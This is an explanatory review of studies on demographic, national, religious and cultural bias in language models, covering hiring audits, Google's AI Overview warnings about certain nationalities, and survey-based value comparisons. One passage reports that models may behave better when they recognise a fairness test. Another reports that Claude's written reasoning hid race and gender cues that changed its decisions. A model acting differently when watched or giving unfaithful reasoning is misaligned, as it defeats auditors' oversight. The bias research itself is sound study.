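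The newest models may show even less bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking them to rate, approve or rank people in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White applicants on a five-point scale, and shortlisting rates probably differed by no more than half a percentage point.

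Being listed first affected a candidate's rank at least as much as race or gender did. In rankings of four candidates, the first candidate listed gained 0.11 places on average. Vohra and Ravikiran also planted known disparities to check that their test could find bias. The test reliably detected shifts of a quarter of a place or more, but not the much smaller ones that researchers disagree about. They could rule out a small ranking penalty only for hiring, so the results for loans and triage are less reassuring.

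Models might also behave better when they recognize a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models a request to rank identical candidates and asked what it was for, 89% of the answers called it a test of fairness or bias. To disguise the purpose, they gave the candidates different qualifications and balanced these across racial groups over many prompts. The models then mentioned fairness only 2% of the time and still showed no detectable racial preference. Recognizing the test is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

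### Higher salary estimates for men

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that models consistently estimated higher salaries for men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

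However, the versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. The men's résumés used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. In a further test on 300 résumés, the researchers varied wording and gender separately. Stereotypically male wording raised the estimates in all eight combinations tested. A man's name, title and pronouns raised them in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. So the headline figures combine a reaction to gender with a reaction to how the applicant is described.

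### Adding a company and a selective quota

Most name tests use short, artificial prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested prompts that look more like real hiring tasks. They told models to avoid discrimination, using four different instructions, and averaged the results. With simple prompts, the models treated groups almost equally. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page.

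Adding details from Meta to the prompt raised Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every gap favoured Black candidates over White candidates or women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller.

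Gaps of similar size remained when the researchers deleted phrases in Meta's description about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which could have encouraged these choices. The instructions against discrimination are another possible cause, since all the reported averages come from prompts that contained such an instruction. They are unlikely to be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues found smaller preferences in the same direction with a prompt that didn't mention discrimination.

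Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. Neither race nor gender appeared in the model's written reasoning for any of them.

### Editing race and gender out of the model's calculations

Because instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Models often represent a concept such as gender as a direction in that space. Their method, affine concept editing, moves every point to a neutral position along the directions for race and gender.

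1. **Find the averages.** The researchers run the model on texts about two groups, such as Black and White people, and average the internal numbers for each group.
2. **Find the direction.** They subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual variation, and scale the result to a length of one. They call this direction u.
3. **Find the midpoint.** They measure how far along u each group's average lies and take the halfway point, b.
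4. **Move new text to the midpoint.** For each list of numbers v that the model produces while reading a résumé, they apply the formula below.

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the position of v along the direction u. Suppose, as an invented example, that the group averages are 3 and 1, so b is 2, and that two applicants' résumés produce positions of 2.8 and 1.1. The formula moves the first down by 0.8 and the second up by 0.9, so both end at 2. It leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged, so the model can still distinguish a good résumé from a poor one. The researchers make this edit for race and gender at every layer and every token.

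In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only clue to race was a link to a college, such as the historically Black Howard University. The researchers found the directions using a separate set of texts, so the models were probably reacting to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

The method lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. Only someone with access to the model's internal numbers can apply the method, so an employer who uses a closed model through its normal interface has to rely on the developer. The hiring tests covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, and they generally omitted detailed job descriptions.

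### Harsher words for men who behave badly

Hiring tests measure unequal outcomes, but a model can also judge people unequally in the tone of its advice. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which a user describes their own bad behaviour and asks for an opinion. In one, the user keeps a few beehives with a partner and diverts the money meant for the bees' winter sugar. One version begins "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". The researchers gave both versions to ten models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

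The scenarios cover intimate relationships and public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the ten models tested, also rated every model's answers on six measures. The table shows the average difference across the ten models, where positive numbers mean higher ratings for men.

| Measure | Intimate conflicts | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive words per answer | +3.3 | +1.2 |
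| Therapeutic or mitigating words per answer | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| Share of answer that shows empathy for the user | −9 points | −4 points |
| Share of answer that corrects or lectures the user | +14 points | +9 points |
| Full blame placed on the user | +23 points | +6 points |

In intimate conflicts, every model was harsher on men on all six measures. The gap in full blame ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37 points for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Severity ratings for public conflicts hardly differed by gender. The gaps usually narrowed as the misconduct became more serious, which suggests that models rely more on gender when a case leaves room for interpretation.

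A biased judge probably doesn't explain these results. When the researchers replaced Gemini with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the direction of the gap stayed the same in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people also compared 200 pairs of answers without being told the user's gender, and their majority view matched Gemini's on 76% to 83% of pairs, depending on the measure.

In the intimate scenarios, a male user always has a girlfriend and a female user always has a boyfriend, so the partner's gender changes along with the user's. The models may therefore be reacting to the gender of the person harmed. Only the public scenarios vary the user's gender alone, and the gaps there were much smaller. Adding same-sex couples would help separate the two explanations.

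Models may also assume that a controlling man is more dangerous than a controlling woman. This could justify a stronger warning in a case of violence, but it is a weaker reason for blaming the man more over money or privacy. The blame gap was smaller for minor violence (19 points) than for invasions of privacy (26 points). Physical danger therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason for the blame gap, although the gap in punitive words was largest for violence.

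### Choosing whose lives count more

Some researchers ask models directly which people they value more. Mazeika and colleagues introduced an influential method in *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which a model repeatedly chooses between outcomes that involve different numbers of people from different groups. From these choices, the researchers estimate a curve for each group, with value rising with the logarithm of the number of people. They then calculate an exchange rate, which is how many people in one group the model values as much as a given number in another.

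For example, suppose the value of saving N people is ln(N) for country A and ln(N) + 0.69 for country B. Saving ten people in B has a value of 2.30 + 0.69 = 2.99, about the same as saving 20 people in A. The model therefore appears to value a life in B twice as much as a life in A. Varying the numbers helps distinguish a strong preference from a slight one. Measured this way, GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

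The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It compares people, companies and countries in pairs. The questions about countries are which one the model trusts more as a force for good, and which one's growing influence it would welcome more. A country's rank may therefore reflect the model's view of its government, and is weak evidence of how the model values the lives of its people.

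The dashboard converts the choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. A lead of 100 points means the model is expected to choose the higher-ranked option about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means about 91%. The scores measure how consistently a model prefers one option, but not how much it would give up for that option, so a model could choose one country every time because of a very slight preference.

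The main objection, as with the word-sorting task, is that a forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose women in 54.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman, but it chose the candidate in its preferred position, first or second on the list, 92.8% of the time. The dashboard runs each question in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option produces a tie. However, it runs each order only once and discards refusals. If a model refuses many comparisons, its ranking depends on the few it answers.

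Letting models decline to choose can change the result completely. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, all five models gave the same rank every time to candidates who differed only in race or only in a hobby. This does not refute the exchange rates, because hiring is not the same as choosing whom to save.

*Utility Engineering* reports that models' choices are highly coherent and become more so as models get larger. This is a reason to take these preferences seriously, because random answers would not be coherent. But a model's choices could also be coherent if it consistently applied a rule, such as favouring people from poorer countries, only to this kind of question. The evidence would be better if a model's valuations predicted how it treated people in an ordinary task, such as allocating aid.

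### What decides the direction of the bias

Post-training is the most likely reason for the shift towards women and Black applicants in hiring. Text from a society with a history of discrimination gives a model no obvious reason to favour them, whereas developers' efforts to reduce discrimination could overcorrect. Si and colleagues found some direct evidence in their own task when they compared versions of the open model Qwen3. Training it to follow instructions often increased its harsher treatment of men. But Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, which is not enough to establish a general change between generations.

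Adding realistic detail to a prompt seems to affect whether a bias appears, and how large it is, more than it affects which group benefits. Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps after adding company information, but always in the same direction. A near-zero result from a simple prompt is therefore a poor predictor of the result from a detailed one. The newest models may be more robust, but Vohra and Ravikiran's result doesn't settle this because they also used minimal prompts.

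Models with the same name can favour different groups depending on the task. GPT-3.5 favoured women when An and colleagues asked it to score résumés, but favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no answer and when Keita and colleagues asked for a salary. The researchers may have used different versions of the model, and their résumés differed. But Vohra and Ravikiran cite an earlier audit in which the same groups gained when models chose whom to hire and lost when models set salaries. An employer who has tested a model's shortlists for bias therefore also needs to test its salary recommendations.

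## Nationality and religion

In August 2026 the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout filmed herself typing into Google that she was alone with an Italian ("je suis seule avec un italien"), and then that she was alone with an Algerian. Google often shows an AI Overview, a short answer written by a language model, above its usual links. According to *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans* (Saliou, 2026), the first answer recommended enjoying the Italian's charm, and the second gave the numbers for calling and texting the emergency services in case she felt in danger.

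The two prompts in this test differed by one word. The French grammar shows that a woman is writing about a man, but neither prompt contains a question or any hint of a threat, so the two should be treated equally. The contrast was a little less stark than many retellings suggest, because the answer about the Italian also included advice to trust her intuition if she felt unsafe.

The newspaper *Charente Libre* tried more nationalities in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The table shows some of the answers, as reported in *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (Sébastien A., 2026).

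| The man is | Main points of Google's answer |
|---|---|
| Spanish | A phrase in Spanish for suggesting a coffee or a beer |
| French | A romantic meeting or first date |
| Salvadoran | A chance to talk about food, coffee or volcanoes |
| Mexican | A question about whether the situation is romantic, friendly or professional |
| Moroccan | A question about feeling threatened, with police and domestic violence numbers |
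| Algerian | Advice to go somewhere well lit and alert a friend or relative, with emergency numbers |
| Nigerian | Advice to find a public place or a room that locks, and not to share bank details |

### When it happened, and what Google changed

An English-language version of the report had spread from Reddit before the French video appeared. On August 20, Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, confirmed that "I'm alone with an African" produced advice to lock the door and call the emergency services. Google replied on X the same day that the results were "not what they should be". Alicia C'est Tout posted the French video on August 23. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, gives that date for the start of users' tests, but it fits only the French tests.

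Google said that the problem was not limited to one group. It also told Futurism that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag, according to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026). That may explain why warnings appeared at all, but it can't explain why the results differed for the Italian and the Algerian, since both sentences contain the word.

The English nationality queries became neutral after Futurism contacted Google, although a query about someone from Virginia Beach still produced the warning. The French queries evidently needed a separate fix, or the first one had not fully worked. By August 26, Hajdari reports, the same prompts brought requests for context or generic replies. On October 2, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) described a similar contrast in Russian, with suggestions for pleasant ways to spend time with a Belarusian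 and safety advice about an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people from the Caucasus. Life.ru receives Russian state funding and is a weak source, but if the report is right, Google had corrected particular queries without removing the underlying problem.

Saliou's outlet, Next, also tested the standalone Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three favoured the Western nationalities it tried over several African ones. All three presented Roma people as dangerous. Only Gemini responded to the bare statement, so Next rephrased it as a direct question for ChatGPT and Claude. The results suggest that the bias isn't limited to Google, but these tests did not exactly replicate the search test.

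### What a few screenshots can show

One pair of screenshots shows that a system can give those two answers, but not how often it does. In Common Sense Media's *Google’s AI Search is failing kids*, testers who repeated a single history question got materially different AI Overviews 43% of the time. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, writes that results probably vary by place, time and user.

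Suppose Google attached a warning to 30% of all such queries, whatever the nationality. Someone who searched once for each man would have a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of getting a warning for the Algerian but not the Italian, and the same chance of the reverse. If 1,000 people tried it, about 210 would have a shocking pair of screenshots, with a warning for the Algerian alone. People would probably share those and ignore the roughly 210 reversed pairs, so the system would look prejudiced even though it treated the two men the same on average.

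Chance is nevertheless a poor explanation for this case. Journalists who ran their own tests in two languages found warnings concentrated on African and South Asian origins, and Google accepted that the results were wrong. The size of the gap remains unknown. Twenty fresh searches for each nationality would have helped greatly to measure it. If they had produced 18 warnings about Algerians and two about Italians, for example, the odds against a coincidence would have been more than a million to one. Nobody can now run that test on the August version, because Google has changed the answers.

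The system also didn't simply rank rich countries above poor ones. The Salvadoran got a friendly answer, and Hajdari cites a query about a Haitian where the system replied that nationality made no difference.

An AI Overview also depends on more than a language model. The feature combines a custom version of Gemini with Google's search ranking, as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) explains, so the web pages it retrieves can shape the answer. In July 2026, critics complained of the opposite bias after comparing the answers to "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a Black doctor. One called the result "peak woke". Google replied that the answer drew on particular web pages and that Gemini on its own did not give it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). In the August case, Next's results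 for the standalone chatbots make it unlikely that retrieved pages were the whole cause.

### An audit built from Reddit posts

Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, avoids the problem of selected screenshots with a larger test of 12,000 Reddit posts, 3,000 each in English, Spanish, French and German. The posts are split equally among gender, race and religion. Sun translated only the search terms and kept the posts as people had written them, whereas most multilingual tests translate English examples and so carry American stereotypes into other languages. Three native speakers judged each candidate post, and Sun kept it only if all three agreed on the kind of stereotype and on whether it was positive or negative.

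For race and religion, the model chooses between two versions of a sentence that differ only in the group named (White or Black, Christian or Muslim). Gender needs a different design in languages with grammatical gender. In the Spanish "Ella es ____" ("She is ____"), the pronoun requires the feminine *ingeniera* rather than the masculine *ingeniero*, so a model could choose correctly from grammar alone. Sun therefore leaves two blanks, as in "____ works as ____ at a technology company", and offers *Él* with *ingeniero* or *Ella* with *ingeniera*. Both pairs are grammatical, so the association between gender and job can influence the choice.

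Each of six models answered every item ten times. The score for an item is:

imbalance = 2 × |stereotyped answers − 5| ÷ 10

The score measures how lopsided a model's choices are, whether they lean toward stereotyped answers or away from them. Out of ten answers, five stereotyped ones give a score of 0, two or eight give 0.6, and none or ten give 1. The table shows the average scores for the six models.

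| Language | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| French | 0.250 | 0.285 | 0.317 |
| Spanish | 0.310 | 0.305 | 0.330 |
| German | 0.285 | 0.323 | 0.350 |

Religion had the highest score for every model in every language. This doesn't show that models are most prejudiced about religion, because a model that always refused to link Muslims with intolerance would score as high as one that always made the link. The posts also differ between categories in topic and severity, so the religious ones may have led to more consistent answers.

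The differences are also small. Random answers, like ten coin tosses, rarely split exactly five to five, and Sun calculates that they would score 0.246 on average, equivalent to a split of about 6.2 to 3.8. The overall average for religion is 0.313, or about 6.6 to 3.4. In English, all three averages are close to the random score.

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored between 0.17 and 0.19 in English, well below 0.246, the lowest average that independent answers could produce over so many items, however fair the model. One possible cause is a tendency to pick options by their position. If each version came first in five of the ten repeats, a model that always picked the first option would score 0, whatever it associated with Muslims or Christians. Sun recommends checking whether the repeated answers depended on one another. Until someone checks this, the lower scores of the three commercial models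 are weak evidence that they are fairer than the three open ones.

English posts with negative gender stereotypes produced more lopsided choices than posts with positive ones (0.293 against 0.200). Posts from Australian forums scored higher than those from Canadian forums (0.279 against 0.220), and Mexican posts scored higher than Spanish ones (0.329 against 0.301). All six models showed both country differences in all three categories. The gap was largest in gender for Australia and Canada, and in religion for Mexico and Spain.

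A test in English or Spanish can therefore give different results depending on where its examples come from. The forums differ in topic and vocabulary, so the figures don't show that Australians are more prejudiced than Canadians or that models treat Australians worse. The six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the audit is more useful for its method than as a description of current systems.

### Muslims and violence since GPT-3

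An earlier experiment showed the direction of the bias much more clearly. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had OpenAI's GPT-3 complete the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. In 66 of the completions, the Muslims were involved in violence. Adding a flattering description of Muslims to the prompt reduced the figure to 20%, which was still higher than for other religious groups. In a separate analogy test, the model matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time.

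GPT-3 had not been through post-training, so it continued prompts with text like its training data. That data presumably included many news stories about terrorism, in which the word "Muslim" is far more common than in accounts of Muslims' everyday lives.

Post-training at first removed much of the obvious bias. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the experiment on InstructGPT, a successor trained to avoid toxic answers, and found few violent completions and only a weak bias against Muslims. When they replaced the religious labels with common names associated with each religion, violent completions became several times as frequent, and the bias was significant again. As with dialect, training had suppressed the reaction to the explicit label but not to an indirect cue. ChatGPT, a later model, showed a much stronger bias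 than InstructGPT with either kind of prompt.

The evidence for more recent systems is patchier. Mitra, who studies information retrieval, reproduced Google's safety warning for "am alone with a muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu", and noted that other users had reported harmful answers about other religions. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* describes screenshots in which the query about a Muslim drew a warning and one about an Israeli did not. This second comparison is harder to interpret because it is between a religion and a nationality, and many Israelis are Muslims.

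The stereotype also changes with the religion. The *StereoTales* stories link Jews with finance and Christians with basic education, and a test for violence alone would miss both links. Sun's audit compares Christians with Muslims and has no results for Jews, Hindus, Sikhs or Buddhists. Mitra's single harmless answer about a Hindu is very little evidence of how models treat Hindus in general.

Religion and nationality are also hard to separate. Nearly all Algerians and Moroccans are Muslims, so a warning about an Algerian could be a reaction to the person's nationality or religion. But Islam can't account for all of Google's warnings, since most Indians are Hindus and about half of Nigerians are Christians. Asking about an Algerian Christian and an Algerian Muslim, many times each, would help separate the effects of religion and nationality.

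### Job suggestions, names and rankings of places

Nationality can affect ordinary advice too. In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, Salinas and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA to recommend jobs for people who differed in gender and nationality. Both models consistently suggested lower-paid work for Mexicans. This is less dramatic than a warning to call the police, but probably more harmful if it persists. Users can see that the warning is absurd, but someone who gets a list of warehouse and kitchen jobs can't see what the model would have suggested to a person of another nationality.

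Language models can react to a nationality that is implied only by a name. *Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio et al., 2025) replaced nationality labels such as "Mexican" in BBQ questions with names typical of the country. On the ambiguous questions, GPT-4o kept 68% of its errors and the smaller GPT-4o mini kept 76%. Deleting the nationality from a form but leaving the name would therefore be a poor safeguard. The models may also have been reacting to religion. "Mohamed" is common in dozens of countries and suggests a religion more strongly than any one nationality, so name tests can show that a model reacts without showing whether nationality or religion caused the reaction.

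Model outputs contain judgments about places as well as the people from them. In *The Silicon Gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham sent ChatGPT more than 20 million queries, most of which made it choose which of two places had more of some quality, such as smarter or happier people. They combined the choices into rankings, in which richer regions, above all in North America and Western Europe, tended to place highest and much of Africa near the bottom.

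A language model has more to draw on for places that people often write about in English, and it may repeat familiar tropes about other places. It may also answer a vague question with a measurable proxy. If asked where people are smarter, for instance, it could favour the country with more famous universities, though that reflects wealth more than intelligence.

The large number of queries makes chance an unlikely explanation for the rankings, but the objection to forced choices remains. The same model would very probably reject the premise if a user asked it openly whether Nigerians are intelligent. The rankings are good evidence of which places ChatGPT associates with success, but much weaker evidence of what it would tell a user who hadn't asked it to pick one place over another.

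### When real statistics are no defence

A common defence of such answers is that groups really do differ and the model has merely learned the facts. Sometimes this is right. Nationality determines who needs a visa, and a model asked which of two countries has the higher life expectancy should not hide the difference. Job advice may reasonably mention work permits or the recognition of foreign qualifications.

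Even if crime rates differ, the defence fails for the Algerian in the same room, because a small difference in risk would justify at most a small difference in advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 100,000 encounters with a man from country A ends in an assault, and three in 100,000 with a man from country B. The risk is three times as high with men from B, but 99,997 of every 100,000 encounters with them are harmless. If a risk of three in 100,000 justifies emergency numbers, it is hard to see why a risk of one in 100,000 justifies a remark about charm.

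The answers also didn't follow crime statistics consistently. For much of the past few decades, El Salvador had one of the highest murder rates in the world and Algeria a low one, but Google's system suggested chatting to the Salvadoran about volcanoes. A country's murder rate is a poor guide to how its emigrants behave, which is another reason not to base the advice on it. The warning to keep bank details from the Nigerian seems to echo stories about email fraud, and is irrelevant to a man who is there in person and has not mentioned money.

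Another version of the defence concerns the user. People rarely tell a search engine whom they are alone with, and perhaps those who say they are with an Algerian are more often frightened than those who say they are with an Italian. A system that had learned this would be predicting its users correctly. But it would partly be predicting their prejudice, and by answering with police numbers it would confirm to nervous users that there was something to fear. It could serve frightened users equally well by asking everyone whether they feel safe, which is close to what Google's system was doing by August 26.

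Job recommendations are harder to judge, because average earnings do differ between nationalities. The average is relevant only if it adds something to what the prompt already says about the person. For a laid-off accountant from Mexico, the average wage of Mexican workers in the United States is nearly irrelevant once the prompt includes the profession. When the prompt gives no profession, a recommendation based on the average is a guess, which is worse for a qualified person than a question about their experience would be.

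## How GPT models' values were compared with those of human populations

A model can show value bias even when the prompt names no group, such as when it is asked how important God is or whether abortion is justifiable. To measure this bias, researchers give a model the questions from an international survey and compare its answers with people's. The two best-known studies found that OpenAI's GPT models answer most like people in WEIRD societies. The studies differ on which countries are closest, and even the closest country may be a poor match.

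### GPT as one more country

In *Which Humans?*, released in September 2023, Atari and colleagues treated GPT as an extra country in the World Values Survey. They used the survey's seventh round, for which interviewers questioned people between mid-2017 and early 2022, mostly in their homes. The cleaned data included answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations.

The researchers put the same questions to GPT through OpenAI's API. The paper's main text identifies the model only as "GPT", so the results describe one OpenAI model from 2023 or earlier and may not apply to later models. The researchers collected 1,000 answers per question to get a sample about as large as a country's. These aren't equivalent to answers from 1,000 people, because they vary with the model's sampling rather than with differences between individuals.

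After data cleaning, 262 variables remained, covering subjects such as trust, religion, family and politics. The answer scales differ in length, so the researchers normalized the variables to stop questions with long scales from dominating the result. They then calculated how far apart the populations were and grouped them by hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar populations first, then merges the most similar groups until all the populations form a single tree.

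GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay. The next closest group contained Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. The researchers repeated part of the analysis on six separate sets of questions, including sets on happiness, trust and economic values, and found similar patterns. GPT was particularly close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes.

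### What the correlation of −0.70 means

The study's most quoted figure is a correlation of −0.70 between how closely a nation's answers resemble GPT's and how culturally distant that nation is from the United States. Atari and colleagues measured resemblance by correlating GPT's answers with each nation's average answers across all the variables. A nation's resemblance score is high if its people and GPT tend to score high on the same items and low on the same items. The measure of cultural distance, which Muthukrishna and colleagues had published in 2020, was available for 49 of the nations.

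The more a nation's culture differs from that of the United States, the less its people's answers tend to resemble GPT's. A correlation of −1 would put all 49 nations on a single downward line, and 0 would mean no such trend. The correlation of −0.70 is strong but allows exceptions, with cultural distance accounting for about half of the variation in resemblance (0.70² = 0.49). It measures a trend across nations, not how often GPT agrees with Americans. It comes from the survey answers, although the paper's abstract seems to attach it to cognitive tasks.

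The correlation held when the researchers used only the nations' rank order (−0.72), and when they allowed for neighbouring countries tending to answer alike. However, it is not fully independent of the clustering result. If GPT answers much like Americans, nations that answer very differently from Americans will usually differ from GPT too. The distances that Muthukrishna and colleagues published also come from World Values Survey data. The correlation does add evidence that resemblance declines gradually across many countries, so the result doesn't depend on a few extreme cases.

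People in more economically developed countries also tend to give answers more like GPT's. A country's resemblance to GPT had a correlation of 0.85 with both income per person (on a logarithmic scale) and the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The correlation with the share of people who use the internet was 0.69. Resemblance to GPT was therefore correlated with wealth at least as strongly as with cultural similarity to the United States. These correlations can't show which factor matters most, because rich countries also tend to have more schooling and better internet access.

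A later study, *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-3.5 Instruct with people in 64 countries and territories on 47 questions about social values. It scored each country separately on the five parts of the WEIRD label (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). When all five scores were analysed together, only "rich" and "Western" still predicted resemblance to the model, and "rich" was the stronger predictor. The model also matched East Asian populations and Russia relatively well. Describing its values as "Western" is slightly misleading, because the populations it matches worst are poor as well as non-Western.

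### Shampoo, hair and beard

Atari and colleagues also tested GPT on two tasks that don't ask about values. One is the triad task, in which a participant sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and chooses the two that are most closely related. Psychologists call it analytic to pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, and holistic to pair hair with shampoo because people use one on the other. People in WEIRD societies choose analytic pairings more often than people elsewhere.

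The researchers queried GPT 1,100 times with 20 triads and compared its choices with data from 31 human populations. GPT came closest to people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Thirty of the human samples came from a website where people take psychological tests, so they probably represent their countries less well than the World Values Survey does. For the other sample, researchers individually interviewed Mapuche people, who are indigenous to Chile and Argentina. GPT may also have treated the task as a vocabulary exercise, in which grouping words by category is the expected answer. It would then choose "hair" and "beard" even without the general preference for categories that would resemble a human thinking style.

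The second task concerns how people describe themselves, which psychologists study by asking participants to complete sentences that begin "I am". People in WEIRD societies tend to mention personal qualities, such as being hard-working, while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. The researchers asked GPT, again 1,100 times, for ten ways an average person might identify themselves. Its lists resembled those of WEIRD participants, with few references to relationships.

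The human participants described themselves, whereas GPT described an imagined average person, so their answers are not fully comparable. The comparison is still informative because most people don't live in WEIRD societies, and GPT would have mentioned roles and relatives more often if it had described the average person accurately.

### Uruguay, and the difference between nearest and near

Uruguay's place beside the United States complicates the main finding, and popular accounts tend to leave it out. For example, *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026) names Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand as the closest countries, without mentioning Uruguay. Uruguay is a fairly prosperous and unusually secular democracy, which makes its position less surprising. Whether it counts as WEIRD depends on how researchers define "Western". *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*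 (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) uses a classification that excludes nearby Argentina and Chile, although both meet the other criteria.

The other, more serious complication appeared when Atari and colleagues checked their clustering with principal component analysis, which finds combinations of questions that account for as much of the variation in the data as possible. The first two combinations explained 34.3% of the variation, and GPT again fell near the Western countries on these. But on the third and fourth, GPT was an outlier from the human populations. The researchers concluded that GPT is unlike any human population overall, although the populations closest to it are WEIRD.

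An invented example shows how both statements can be true. Suppose that most countries are about 5 units from their nearest neighbour, while GPT is 9 units from its nearest neighbour, the United States, and 20 from Ethiopia. GPT is then closer to the United States than to Ethiopia, but it is still less like the United States than most countries are like their nearest neighbour. A ranking of countries by their distance from GPT would show only the first of these facts.

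### Ten questions and a map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used far fewer questions but tested more models. The final version, published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024, covers five models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024: GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o.

The researchers placed each model on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, a chart that political scientists use to compare countries. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and different sexual orientations. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, authority and family, to secular values.

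A country's position depends on ten survey questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, priorities for the country and the qualities children should learn. Some of these are odd questions to ask a model, such as the one about national pride, because a model has no nationality.

To build the map, Tao and colleagues combined the World Values Survey with a similar European survey, giving 393,536 sets of answers from 2005 to 2022. They used principal component analysis to find two weighted combinations of the ten questions, one for each axis. Each person's scores on these combinations then go through the survey organization's standard rescaling:

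x = 1.81 × first score + 0.38

y = 1.61 × second score − 0.01

A country's position on the map is the average x and y of its respondents. The researchers had enough data to place 107 countries and territories. The two axes account for 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so two populations can be close on the map and still differ in ways it doesn't show.

The researchers then gave each model the ten questions in English, with an instruction to answer as "an average human being". Repeating the same prompt would have added little because the temperature was set to zero, so they used ten versions of the instruction, with wordings such as "a typical person", "an individual" and "a world citizen". They tested GPT-3 with only one wording because OpenAI withdrew it before they could try more.

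To place a model on the map, the researchers expressed each answer relative to the human average for that question. For example, if people rated the importance of God at 7 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 (these numbers are invented), a model that answered 4 would be one standard deviation below the average, which would move it towards the secular end. They applied the same weights and rescaling as for people, and averaged the model's positions across the ten wordings.

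The distance between a model and a country is the length of a straight line between their points:

d = √[(x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²]

If a model were at (2.0, 1.0) and a country at (1.9, 1.2), the distance would be √(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.22. A country at (−1.0, −1.0) would be √(9 + 4) = 3.61 away. The table gives the reported distances for the four models with ten wordings.

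| Model | Nearest country | Farthest country | Average distance from all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden, 0.24 | Jordan, 5.14 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4 | Australia, 0.86 | Jordan, 4.19 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands, 0.21 | Jordan, 4.34 | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland, 0.20 | Jordan, 4.10 | 2.42 |

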